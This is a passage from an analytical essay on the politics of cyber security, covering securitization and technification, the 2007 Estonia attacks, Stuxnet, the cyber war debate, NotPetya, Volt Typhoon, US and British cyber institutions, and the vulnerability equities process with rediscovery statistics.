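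Gomez and Villar interpret the whole pattern as a product of heuristics, mental shortcuts that people use when they lack information. On their account, students who knew little about computers saw two similar countries and assumed that what had happened in one could happen in the other. Gomez and Villar inferred these shortcuts from the ratings and did not observe them. The students were also probably not mistaken. The text described the countries as nearly identical in how they used cyberspace and gave no details about their technology, so an attack on one was a fair reason to worry about the other.

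The second experiment repeated the test with 112 students of computer science and related subjects, whom Gomez and Villar call experts. Their ratings did not differ significantly between versions. Gomez and Villar take this to support the view that knowledge protects people from false comparisons, though they concede that the result is inconclusive. With only 28 people for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the effect of harm abroad was close to significant. Knowledge may have made the computer science students' ratings less sensitive to the version they read, but they were no less worried than the other students, as their average rating was slightly higher, at 5.71.

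Renaud and Dupuis reviewed the wider research on fear appeals, most of it from fields such as health and road safety, and then a sample of cyber security studies. According to the main theories, a good fear appeal has to convince people that the threat is serious, that it could affect them, that the recommended action works, and that they can carry it out. People who accept the threat but doubt the remedy tend to deal with their fear rather than the danger, for instance by denying the problem or avoiding the subject. A drama about the collapse of the power grid would do badly by this standard, since viewers can do almost nothing to protect the grid.

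Fear can also do harm. American programmes known as "Scared Straight" took troubled adolescents to meet prison inmates, to frighten them into behaving. Later studies found harmful effects. Renaud and Dupuis also found evidence from other fields that fear works better for prompting a single act than a repeated one. This is a problem for computer security, where making one backup and never another does little good.

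The cyber security studies that Renaud and Dupuis sampled generally found that fear appeals had a positive effect. But more than half did not measure whether participants were afraid, and most looked at participants only once. The studies usually recorded what people intended to do or said they had done. Renaud and Dupuis chose the sample to be representative rather than complete and favored leading journals and much-cited work, so prominent papers had weak methods too. They concluded that the field needed more well-designed studies before anyone could say whether fear appeals work in cyber security.

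These studies mainly test whether fear makes people lock their phones or choose better passwords. Even a clear answer would leave open whether fear makes citizens accept surveillance or a larger military role, which also matters for securitization. It might do so even if it had no effect on people's own security habits, because accepting a government measure takes no effort or skill.

### Technification

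When an official tells people to fear something they cannot assess themselves, they have to rely on experts. Technification goes beyond this reliance by also treating the issue as politically neutral. An engineer who reports that a flaw lets an intruder open a valve is using expertise. If a minister then announces that the flaw leaves no choice except to monitor all network traffic, the minister is technifying a political decision, because the flaw does not determine who should monitor whom.

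Computer scientists often pass as neutral, even when they speak in public about what the country should fear, partly because their subject is hard to learn and changes quickly. Military and commercial secrecy also hides much of the evidence, and Nissenbaum warned in 2005 that published estimates of damage may be wildly exaggerated or understated for strategic reasons. Hansen and Nissenbaum contrast computer security with environmental politics, where the public is expected to know more and has watched scientists and campaigners argue over evidence for years. People therefore see at least some environmental experts as political actors.

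Technification can look like desecuritization when talk of emergency dies down, but it leaves the issue with specialists instead of reopening the debate. It can also happen while the emergency continues. Hansen and Nissenbaum think this combination makes cyber security especially powerful, because officials take the issue out of normal politics twice, first by calling it a threat to survival and then by calling it technical. A citizen who objects has to answer two claims, that there is no time to argue and that he or she would not understand the issue.

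The same process changed the image of the hacker. Nissenbaum (2004), which Hansen and Nissenbaum draw on, found that Western policymakers and media once described hackers as geeky, apolitical and driven by a boyish wish to break codes, but later as thieves, vandals and even terrorists. Some hackers tried to reclaim the word, and activists defended hacking as a form of dissent, but by then few people on either side saw hacking as an innocent game.

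This change was partly justified, since organised criminals did take up hacking. But the new image grouped together a teenager who breaks into a system out of curiosity, a protester who blocks a website and a gang that steals card numbers. They may all use similar techniques, but their motives and the harm they do differ. Hackers also know much of what the experts consulted by officials know, so whether someone counts as an expert or a danger depends largely on whom that person works for. This became a practical problem when legislators wrote laws against hacking that also covered people looking for flaws in order to report them.

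### Who attacked Iran?

The search for the makers of Stuxnet shows how technical authority can carry over into politics. Stuxnet was malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Dunn Cavelty (2018), in *Cybersecurity Research Meets Science and Technology Studies*, uses the case to ask who has the authority to make claims about a cyber incident and how one account becomes "the truth".

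Brian Krebs, a journalist who blogs about computer security, broke the news of Stuxnet in July 2010. Other researchers added details, and Ralph Langner, a German specialist, combined them. He argued that Stuxnet was a precision weapon against specific facilities and that its makers must have had inside knowledge of them. In November he named Israel, the United States, Germany or Russia as the most likely culprits. People soon generally accepted that the United States and Israel were responsible, although security experts kept debating it. In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times, citing government sources, described a joint operation by American and Israeli intelligence, and his account became the standard one.

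Langner's analysis of the code could show what Stuxnet was built to do, but not which government had ordered it. To guess that, Dunn Cavelty notes, he asked who stood to benefit, as any newspaper reader could have done. His guess probably got more attention because he had been right about the code. After Sanger's report, the attribution rested on the authority of officials whose evidence the public could not examine. It seems to have been correct, but people accepted it for very different reasons than they had accepted the analysis of the code.

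While experts argued over who wrote the program, it was easy to neglect the questions of whether any government should secretly sabotage another country's industrial equipment and who should have to approve it. Code analysis cannot answer those questions. Nobody had to suppress them, because they don't naturally come up in a debate about attribution.

### The case for leaving it to experts

A defender of technification can reply that many of these questions really are technical. Whether a worm can cross from an office network to a turbine does not depend on a vote, and a parliament that ignored engineers would make worse decisions. The 2003 National Strategy, for example, looked forward to computers as dependable "as turning on the lights or the water". Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that computer scientists consistently disagreed, saying that complex systems behave unpredictably and that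 better programming cannot remove all the danger. More deference to experts would have made the document less utopian.

This is a strong argument against excluding experts, but Hansen and Nissenbaum never proposed that. They want scholars of international relations to learn the main technical methods, and computer scientists to see how their designs affect privacy, access and trust. In practice, this means separating the factual questions in a decision from the others. If a rule required every device to ship with a unique password, for example, engineers could estimate how many break-ins it would prevent, but they would have no special authority on whether the manufacturer or the customer should pay for it, or on what the penalty for breaking it should be.

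Questions of fact are harder to separate from questions of policy when the facts are secret. If only an intelligence agency knows how often intruders have reached the power grid, the public must take its word on the facts and can hardly judge the policy. Independent experts are then the best check available, so the remedy for technification may be to give more experts, from more than one institution, access to the evidence.

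### Routine work and disaster talk

Most cyber security work consists of finding flaws, repairing them and keeping systems running. Little of it consists of speeches, which critics who concentrate on the cyber Pearl Harbor can easily forget. To measure this balance in research, Dunn Cavelty analysed publications on cyber security up to the end of 2016 in two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus. Computer science accounted for 72 per cent of the publications in Web of Science and 61 per cent in Scopus, while the social sciences accounted for 31 and 18 per cent. These shares overlap because a publication can belong to several fields.

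Dunn Cavelty describes a dominant view in which computers are broken objects and security means fixing them. Researchers care little about who caused the insecurity, because they assume that everyone has the same flaws and will benefit equally from the repairs. Politics hardly appears in this view, but she argues that it still shapes the work. The number of publications almost doubled between 2012 and 2014, after political attention had turned to sophisticated attacks such as Stuxnet, though she admits that one can only speculate about the cause. The field's name is also political. American researchers published the most on "cybersecurity", the term that Western governments prefer, while Chinese researchers did so on "information security", which Russia and China favour.

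Publications are only a rough guide to what security staff do every day, and counting them cannot show how much routine work companies and agencies do. The technical literature also discusses disasters. The ten most-cited publications in each database all dealt with electricity networks or industrial control systems, and the most serious danger they described was a long, large-scale power cut. Engineers wrote about it calmly and proposed ways to manage the risk, but they were studying much the same event that Panetta had used to alarm his audience. The catastrophic scenario may therefore have more influence through researchers' choice of topics than through any speech.

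Lacy and Prince argue in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity* that critics should look harder at where experts make their ordinary decisions. They agree with Hansen and Nissenbaum that challenging inflated threats is the first task, but they think technification is also dangerous because of what experts overlook. They borrow the term "organized irresponsibility" from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who used it for how governments, industry and researchers negotiate among themselves what counts as rational and safe. On this view, an expert committee that exaggerates nothing can still fail the public by declaring a risky system acceptable.

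Critics should therefore ask, as Lacy and Prince would, what a calm technical report leaves out, rather than welcome it simply because it avoids hype. Lacy and Prince also take "cyber catastrophists" seriously, their term for people who fear digital disasters that nobody has yet imagined, because these people at least keep asking where the vulnerabilities are. Their questioning is a useful corrective, although a warning about a disaster that nobody can imagine is very hard to test.

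Dunn Cavelty identifies a conflict that routine technical work tends to hide. Engineers securing computer networks try to leave as few flaws as possible, but a state that seeks security by using those networks against its enemies needs some flaws to remain open, even though its own citizens often run the same software.

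## Estonia 2007 and Stuxnet as tests of the idea of cyber war

Until 2007, people who warned of cyber war had to rely mainly on exercises, films and fairly small break-ins. That year they could point to a campaign against an entire country, Estonia, and in 2010 researchers found Stuxnet. Believers in cyber war and sceptics have argued over both cases ever since.

### Three weeks in Estonia

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from a park in central Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many ethnic Russians in Estonia took this as an attack on their place in the country, while many ethnic Estonians saw the memorial as a relic of Soviet occupation. One person died, about 100 were injured and 1,300 were arrested in protests over the move, according to press reports cited by Hansen and Nissenbaum, but the computer attacks that followed injured nobody.

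The attacks on Estonia lasted 22 days, according to *Analysis of the 2007 Cyber Attacks against Estonia*. At first, volunteers followed instructions posted on Russian websites and in chat rooms. Later the attackers used botnets to flood their targets with traffic. The targets included the president, parliament, ministries, news sites and the two largest banks. Someone also posted a fake apology in the prime minister's name and drew a Hitler moustache on his photograph.

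*Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, a case summary by CCDCOE, the cyber defence centre that opened in Tallinn in 2008, reports that the largest floods of traffic carried 90 megabits a second for up to ten hours. Many home broadband lines can carry more than that today, but it was enough to overwhelm websites that served a country of 1.3 million people.

Most of the targets were public websites and e-mail. The banks' online services failed for an hour or two at a time, which mattered in a country where most people already banked online. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Estonian denial of service incident*, the defenders also briefly blocked all international web traffic. This relieved the servers but cut off users abroad, so the defence caused some of the disruption. Electricity, water and transport kept working throughout.

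### War in the headlines, but not for NATO

The New York Times called the campaign the "first real war in cyberspace", and Estonia's defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, spoke of a national security situation. A government consultant said that the attackers had tried to send the country back to the Stone Age. Hansen and Nissenbaum explain why such claims were persuasive. Estonia had made digital modernity part of its national identity, in contrast to its Soviet past, so an attack on its websites could seem like an attack on its independence. Foreign readers could imagine their own banks going offline, and fifteen years of warnings had prepared them for such a story.

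Estonia's allies were harder to convince. Estonian officials considered appealing to Article 5 of NATO's treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. But Aaviksoo complained that NATO did not define cyberattacks as a clear military action.

Estonia also could not prove who was responsible. Officials said they had traced some of the early traffic to internet addresses in Vladimir Putin's administration, and the foreign minister accused Russia directly. Russia replied that outsiders could have misused those addresses. The botnets then made the source even harder to find because their traffic came from about 50 countries. StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre for strategic communications, found that most of the malicious traffic was of Russian-language origin, which is equally consistent with a state operation and a crowd of angry nationalists. The only person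 convicted was a local student, whom an Estonian court fined in 2008 for attacking the website of the prime minister's party.

Even with proof, the limited harm would have made Article 5 hard to invoke. The Daily Mail remarked that "in Estonia no one died". James Lewis, a Washington analyst who had long doubted the idea of a digital Pearl Harbor, told the New York Times that anyone who thought Estonia had been brought to its knees should "stop sniffing glue".

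Hansen and Nissenbaum call the case a partial success for securitization. The press accepted the claim of war, but the allies rejected the exceptional measure that would have followed from it. NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon sent technical teams instead. Over the next year NATO adopted a policy on cyber defence, created an authority to manage it and backed the Tallinn centre. It also began to deal with its members' public networks, not just its own secret ones. These were ordinary, reasonable political decisions that didn't depend on believing a war had taken place.

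The language of war and terrorism also obscured a domestic dispute over a statue and the status of Estonia's Russian minority. One Estonian official called the attacks "a kind of terrorism", and Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that the minority's grievances never entered the government's account in the international press. The dispute came to be treated as a technical problem of tracing and blocking traffic.

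The Tallinn centre later invited a group of international lawyers to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Their *Tallinn Manual* (2013), which does not bind NATO or its members, judged a cyber operation mainly by its scale and effects. The lawyers agreed that the attacks on Estonia had not amounted to an armed attack, the level of force that gives a state the right to defend itself, but they were divided over whether Stuxnet had.

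### How Stuxnet worked

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in reactors and bombs. The plant's standard model, the IR-1, was old and fragile, and up to a tenth of these machines failed each year even without sabotage. Stuxnet exploited this weakness. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* reconstructs two versions of the attack from the code and from what people outside Iran knew about the plant:

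1. The attackers first had to get into a control system that had no internet connection. The early version spread when someone opened an infected project file on an engineer's computer. The later one could copy itself through USB sticks and local networks, with the help of several zero-days and stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software.
2. Stuxnet then searched for Siemens industrial controllers set up in a particular way. It infected many other computers but did its physical damage only where it found this arrangement.
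3. The early version closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. Meanwhile it replayed 21 seconds of normal readings in a loop to the control room.
4. The later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges. It raised them from 63,000 to as much as 84,600 revolutions a minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, passing through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.
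5. After each attack it returned the machines to normal and waited before the next one.

The early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Langner thinks the attackers deliberately avoided a catastrophe. They could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. By wearing the machines out slowly, the attackers could make the engineers doubt their own work.

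*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) traces Stuxnet, an American and Israeli operation, to a choice that George W. Bush reportedly faced between supporting an Israeli air strike and continuing diplomacy that might fail. He asked for a third option, and US Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation. The later version of Stuxnet used far more conspicuous methods to spread, and VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, came across it in 2010.

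The usual estimate of the damage comes from Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, which used reports by international inspectors to show that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was just over a tenth of the peak number installed. The normal speed written into Stuxnet's code matched that of the IR-1 centrifuge, and the highest speed was close to the speed at which the IR-1's aluminium rotor would break.

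Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment that Stuxnet targeted, and they also considered that the centrifuges might have failed because a batch was badly made. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. Later writers have been less cautious, such as Aanonsen, who cites Albright and colleagues for an estimate that Stuxnet destroyed more than a thousand. A figure of about 1,000 is plausible, but it is inferred from the number of centrifuges Iran replaced.

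It is also unclear how much the loss hurt Iran. Albright and his colleagues called the effect significant in a follow-up but said that Iran had continued to stockpile enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Iran Times quotes them as adding that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in all, so losing 1,000 would matter. Langner, by contrast, says that Iran had about 5,000 spare machines in the summer of 2010, though he still estimates that the operation set the programme back by two years.

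### What Stuxnet proved

Stuxnet showed that code can damage industrial machinery, even in a guarded plant with no internet connection. Panetta and others who warned of attacks on infrastructure no longer had to rely on laboratory demonstrations.

Stuxnet also showed how difficult such an attack can be. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US naval officer, used the case in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) to test what he called the "Cyber Revolution" thesis. According to that thesis, the internet helps weak states and groups against strong ones, makes attack easier than defence, and weakens deterrence because attackers can stay anonymous. Lindsay found the opposite on each point. Two strong states had attacked a weaker one, with great difficulty, and he argued that cyber options appeal most when deterrence is working. Bombing Natanz could have started a war, so a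 slower, quieter method was attractive.

In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters from 2014, Lindsay debates Lucas Kello, an international relations scholar at Oxford who defends the idea of a cyber revolution. They dispute how much easier attack is than defence. Lindsay notes that the Bush administration reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but it left out the agencies' existing staff, equipment and experience. Iran, by contrast, had used default passwords and left known flaws unrepaired. Once outsiders found Stuxnet, Iran received expert analysis and software repairs for free. Fear of discovery also kept the attackers from doing more damage.

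Langner disagrees that only states can carry out attacks like Stuxnet. He argues that although the code was specific to Natanz, others could use the same methods against ordinary power stations and factories. His own reconstruction gives reason to doubt this, because the early attack required extremely detailed knowledge of the plant. But the later attack was much simpler, and a copycat who didn't mind being noticed could do without most of the disguise. Secret, controlled sabotage over several years therefore takes a lot of resources, while a crude attack on a badly protected plant may take fairly few.

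### The argument over the word "war"

Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, made the sceptics' best-known argument in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, an article he expanded into a book in 2013. He took his definition of war from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Under that definition, an act of war must be at least potentially violent, must use violence to force the enemy to do something, and must have a political purpose that someone eventually makes known. Rid argued that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers.

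The Estonian prime minister had asked how blocking a country's websites differed from blockading its harbours. Rid answered that a naval blockade carries a threat of violence and serves a stated objective, whereas the attacks on Estonian websites did neither and nobody took responsibility for them. Stuxnet had a clear purpose, but Rid called it sabotage because it damaged machines rather than injuring people.

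John Stone, a colleague of Rid's, objected persuasively that acts of war need not kill anyone. If an air force bombed an empty factory, most people would call it an act of war, and it is hard to see why destroying the same machines with code would differ in principle. Some of the lawyers behind the *Tallinn Manual* thought Stuxnet had reached the level of an armed attack, largely for this reason. Rid's definition also does not rule out cyber war in the future. A government that openly used code to open a dam and drown people until its enemy surrendered would meet all three of his conditions.

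In a passage Lindsay quotes from *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke (2013) argues that for coercion or conquest, the internet is generally "an inferior substitute for terrestrial force." Lindsay, who worked with him on a related project, explains why. A state that threatens a cyberattack may have to reveal the flaw it plans to use, and the victim can then repair it. A surprise cyberattack causes temporary damage, which helps only if troops or aircraft exploit the confusion. Otherwise, the attacker has angered an enemy whose strength is intact, as Japan found after attacking Pearl Harbor.

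Later events at Natanz gave some support to this. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz, which suggests that they turned to air strikes when they wanted to destroy the plant rather than hinder it. But Stuxnet may have been meant only to buy time, and Natanz went fifteen years without an air strike, though nobody can say how much of that time was due to the code.

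Kello replied that a threat can matter without amounting to war. He thought small groups could start a crisis that governments would struggle to control, and a state might mistake spying on its networks for the start of an attack. He also asked sceptics, "Where are all the nuclear attacks?" and suggested that the lack of catastrophic cyberattacks might likewise show that states fear retaliation.

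Fear of retaliation probably restrains some governments, but no cyberattack has shown them what to fear in the way Hiroshima did. If the absence of disasters counts as evidence of danger, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against that danger. Kello's worry about accidental crises is easier to test, and Estonia is one of his examples. That dispute involved angry crowds, a nuclear-armed neighbour and talk of Article 5, yet it ended without military escalation.

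More recent debate has been about what attackers have to give up. Aanonsen describes Lennart Maschmeyer's claim that cyber operations face a "trilemma" between speed, intensity and control, in which an attacker who gains one tends to lose the others. Stuxnet fits this fairly well, since its makers kept tight control but worked slowly and did limited damage. Jason Healey, an American scholar of cyber conflict, accepts the trade-offs but thinks states could do more than they suggest. He argued in 2022 that states had not yet been willing to take bigger risks, but that Russia might be willing to after invading Ukraine.

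### Blackouts in Ukraine and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. They had spent months inside the companies' networks. Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within about six hours. In December 2016 a second attack, on a transmission station near Kyiv, cut the capital's electricity use by roughly a fifth for about an hour. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

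These were the first confirmed blackouts caused by hackers. They showed that the first step of the old disaster scenarios was possible, but the later steps, in which banks fail and society breaks down, did not follow. The second attack may have been intended to do more than cause a short blackout. Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable safety equipment, so that restoring the power could have damaged the station. The attempt failed because of a mistake in their code.

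NotPetya came closer than any other incident to the instant, spreading disaster that the warnings described. On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers sent it out through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its victims had no way to recover their data. It spread through whole company networks within minutes, partly because it used a leaked American exploit. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, then the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other firms abroad.

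The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. It never published a breakdown, and the losses that Wired listed in 2018 for six large companies came to a little over $2 billion. Even the lower figure is enormous for a single piece of malware. But the victims rebuilt their systems, Maersk in about ten days, and nobody has confirmed a death. The attack also damaged companies in Russia, because the hackers had gained speed and intensity but lost control, as Maschmeyer would expect.

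NotPetya also led to a court case about what counts as war. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, some of whom refused to pay because the policies excluded warlike action. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a company that had no part in the conflict. The judges were interpreting an insurance contract rather than the law of war.

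### Full-scale war and Volt Typhoon

Russia's invasion of February 2022 is the best available test of Gartzke's argument, because a capable attacker could use both computers and conventional weapons. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which the Ukrainian armed forces used. The attack also cut the remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept generating power. In December 2023, hackers wiped much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million customers lost service, many for days, and some air-raid alerts failed. Kyivstar's owner expected to lose about $95 million in revenue.

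Conventional weapons did far more damage to Ukraine's grid than any cyberattack. Between March and May 2024, Russian missiles and drones knocked out about nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half of its peak demand the previous winter. Healey's prediction has therefore not come true in Ukraine so far, perhaps partly because Ukrainian defenders and foreign companies stopped some of the cyberattacks. In April 2022, for instance, they caught malware aimed at high-voltage substations before it could cut the power.

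The hacking campaign that worries American officials most has caused no known blackout or physical damage. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers, a group it called Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of critical infrastructure in the United States and Guam. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The networks held little of value to ordinary spies, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

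Volt Typhoon's intrusions are good evidence of access and fairly good evidence of intent. They provide little evidence of how long an attack would keep the power or water off, because nobody has seen the group attempt one. Gartzke and Lindsay could accept the warning without changing their minds, since the feared attack would accompany a war, most likely over Taiwan, and would aim to delay American forces.

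But Ukraine's experience may not apply to a conflict between the United States and China. Russia could hit Ukrainian power stations with missiles, whereas China could not do the same to the American mainland without risking nuclear war. A cyberattack might therefore be worth using even if it were less effective than a missile. Its effect would depend partly on whether the utilities could still run their equipment by hand.

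## Military and intelligence control: offensive capability and secrecy

The United States also breaks into foreign networks. Since 2010, one officer has led both the National Security Agency, which spies on those networks, and Cyber Command, which attacks them. This is a form of militarization, which means putting the armed forces in charge of a problem and applying their doctrine, budgets and secrecy to it. In writing about cyber security, the term usually covers intelligence agencies as well.

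Militarization differs from securitization because a government can declare something a threat to survival and still leave civilians to deal with it. Many governments did this with Covid-19. The Bush administration's 2003 cyber strategy gave the leading role to the new Department of Homeland Security, a civilian body. Soldiers and spies can also take over a problem without any public declaration, as the Paris School would expect. Talk of a cyber Pearl Harbor may have made a cyber command easier to fund, but the immediate reason for creating one was an embarrassing case of espionage.

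### One officer, two jobs

In 2008 the Pentagon discovered malware in its classified networks. It had reportedly arrived on a USB stick plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East, and the clean-up took more than a year. In June 2009 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, ordered the creation of US Cyber Command. It began work in May 2010 at Fort Meade in Maryland, beside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, became the first head of Cyber Command, and every later head has held both posts.

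This "dual hat" makes practical sense because breaking into a network to spy on it is already much of the work of sabotaging it, and the country has few people with the necessary skills. But the two jobs conflict when spies want to stay unnoticed in a network that a commander wants to disrupt. One person, responsible for both organisations, settles that conflict, usually in secret.

A 2012 directive from President Obama required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have serious consequences, and other departments could object beforehand. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with a classified directive that let him delegate more decisions to the Pentagon. Congress also classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempted them from the stricter procedure for covert action. The Pentagon then adopted a strategy called "defend forward", which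 meant disrupting hostile activity at its source, even if it fell well short of armed conflict.

On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. The command has also sent teams to look for malware in the networks of allied governments that invited them.

In 2012, Leon Panetta asked for the option to act first against deadly or highly destructive attacks. Six years later, commanders were acting against people who wrote misleading posts, so a power he had justified by the threat of catastrophe had become available for much smaller harms. This is a mixed case under the Copenhagen School's strict test. Congress changed the law by an ordinary vote, so nobody had to break it, but the White House refused for more than a year to show legislators the new directive.

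The dual hat, under which one person leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, was still in place in 2026. Trump fired General Timothy Haugh from both posts in April 2025, and members of both parties condemned the move as political, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Senate did not confirm his successor, Joshua Rudd, until March 2026, when it voted 71 to 29 during a war with Iran. DefenseScoop (2026) described Rudd's cyber background as limited. Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026) reported that the vote followed a Democratic hold-up over his experience and his understanding of the limits on surveillance. Because of the dual hat, Haugh's dismissal left both the country's largest spy agency and its cyber forces without a permanent head for almost a year.

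### Britain's public-facing alternative

Britain also relies on an intelligence agency for cyber security, but gave the defenders a separate public identity. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA. It has its own chief executive and an office in central London that companies can visit without security clearances. Its staff publish advice for households and small firms, help victims of attacks and get fraudulent websites taken down.

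Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so it can draw on GCHQ's intelligence, which a wholly civilian agency might struggle to do. But people who report a security weakness to the NCSC have to trust GCHQ not to exploit it. Britain carries out cyber attacks through a different body, the National Cyber Force, which it set up in 2020 with staff from GCHQ and the armed forces. Intelligence control of cyber security can therefore take quite different forms, and a country can have a public-facing defensive agency without giving up offence.

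### The cyber-security dilemma

GCHQ and the NSA both have to defend software that they also attack. A flaw in Windows that lets an American spy into a Russian ministry also lets a Russian spy into an American hospital. The NSA can make both the ministry and the hospital safer by reporting the flaw to Microsoft, or leave both exposed by keeping it secret. Dunn Cavelty calls this the cyber-security dilemma.

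Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) uses almost the same name for a different problem. It builds on the older idea of a security dilemma, in which one state arms itself for defence and a neighbour, unsure of its motives, arms in response. Buchanan argues that a state has good reason to break into a rival's systems to understand the rival's hackers. If the rival finds the intruder, it cannot tell whether the intruder is there to watch or to prepare an attack, since both begin in the same way. Most intrusions lack the kind of clue found in the Volt Typhoon case, where the networks held little worth stealing.

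Governments could reduce the dilemma Dunn Cavelty describes by reporting more flaws, even without their rivals' cooperation. Buchanan's dilemma depends on what rivals believe, so a state would have to show restraint that rivals could see, which is hard when its operations are secret.

### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

Officials call the competing interests in a flaw "equities". The US government has had a written vulnerability equities process since 2010, but it kept the rules secret for years and published a full charter only in November 2017. Under the charter:

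1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day, and they have five more to declare an interest.
3. If they cannot agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides by majority vote. It includes the Pentagon and the CIA, but also the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security.
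4. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, officials try to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again each year.

Board members consider how many people use the software, how easily someone else could find the flaw and how much harm an attack could do. They weigh these risks against the intelligence the flaw could produce, taking into account whether agencies could get it some other way. They are supposed to favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. But the charter makes a large exception for flaws that an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement or receives from a foreign partner on similar terms, which the agency may not have to submit.

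Outsiders can check little of this. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to an unclassified report, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years. The number it decided to keep secret is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether 39 is most of the total or a small fraction.

Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, two former intelligence specialists, doubt that any committee can decide well which software flaws to disclose. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* quotes their view that the process "is ill-equipped to resolve these questions". The same article points out that a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose if other people rarely find the same flaws. The case for disclosure therefore depends heavily on how often others find them.

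### How often do others find the same flaw?

Two studies from 2017 gave rather different answers. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016, which they believed resembled what an advanced state might hold. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before someone else made the underlying flaw public. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the stockpile.

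Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, reported in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They found that a second party had independently reported 12.7 per cent of the flaws overall, with rates ranging from 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL to 21.9 per cent for Android.

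The first version of the study gave a higher rediscovery rate, 15 to 20 per cent within a year. The Hill reported that figure in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, and people still quote it. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that the figure was wrong because Google's testing software had automatically generated many of the apparent repeats in the Chrome data. They also withdrew a claim about the NSA's own stock of flaws, because nobody outside the agency knows what that stock contains.

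Combining these figures requires assuming that the chance of someone else finding a flaw is the same every year. If that chance is 5.76 per cent and an agency keeps the flaw for 6.9 years, the probability that nobody else has found it by the end is 0.9424^6.9, or about 0.66.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as rediscovery | An outsider made the flaw public | A second party reported it, usually before the repair |
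| Rate | 5.76% a year | 12.7%, treated here as yearly |
| Projected share found in 6.9 years | About 34% | About 61% |

At the discredited rate of 15 per cent, the share would be about two thirds. On these assumptions, an agency's secret is either fairly safe or more likely than not to get out, depending on the rate.

But the assumptions are poor. The chance of a repeat is not the same every year. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of the repeats in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so multiplying their rate over seven years probably overstates the total for flaws like these. However, their count misses some repeats, because people had little reason to report a flaw after a repair came out.

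The lower projection has a worse problem. The 6.9 years is itself an estimate of how long a flaw lasts before it becomes public, so it makes little sense to use a separate rate to calculate what share becomes public in that time. Ablon and Bogart followed the 127 exploits with usable dates and estimated that a quarter were public within about a year and a half and half within about five years, so the share at 6.9 years must be more than half, not a third. The yearly rate comes from a different calculation, the median share of the whole stockpile that became public in a year, and it varied widely from year to year.

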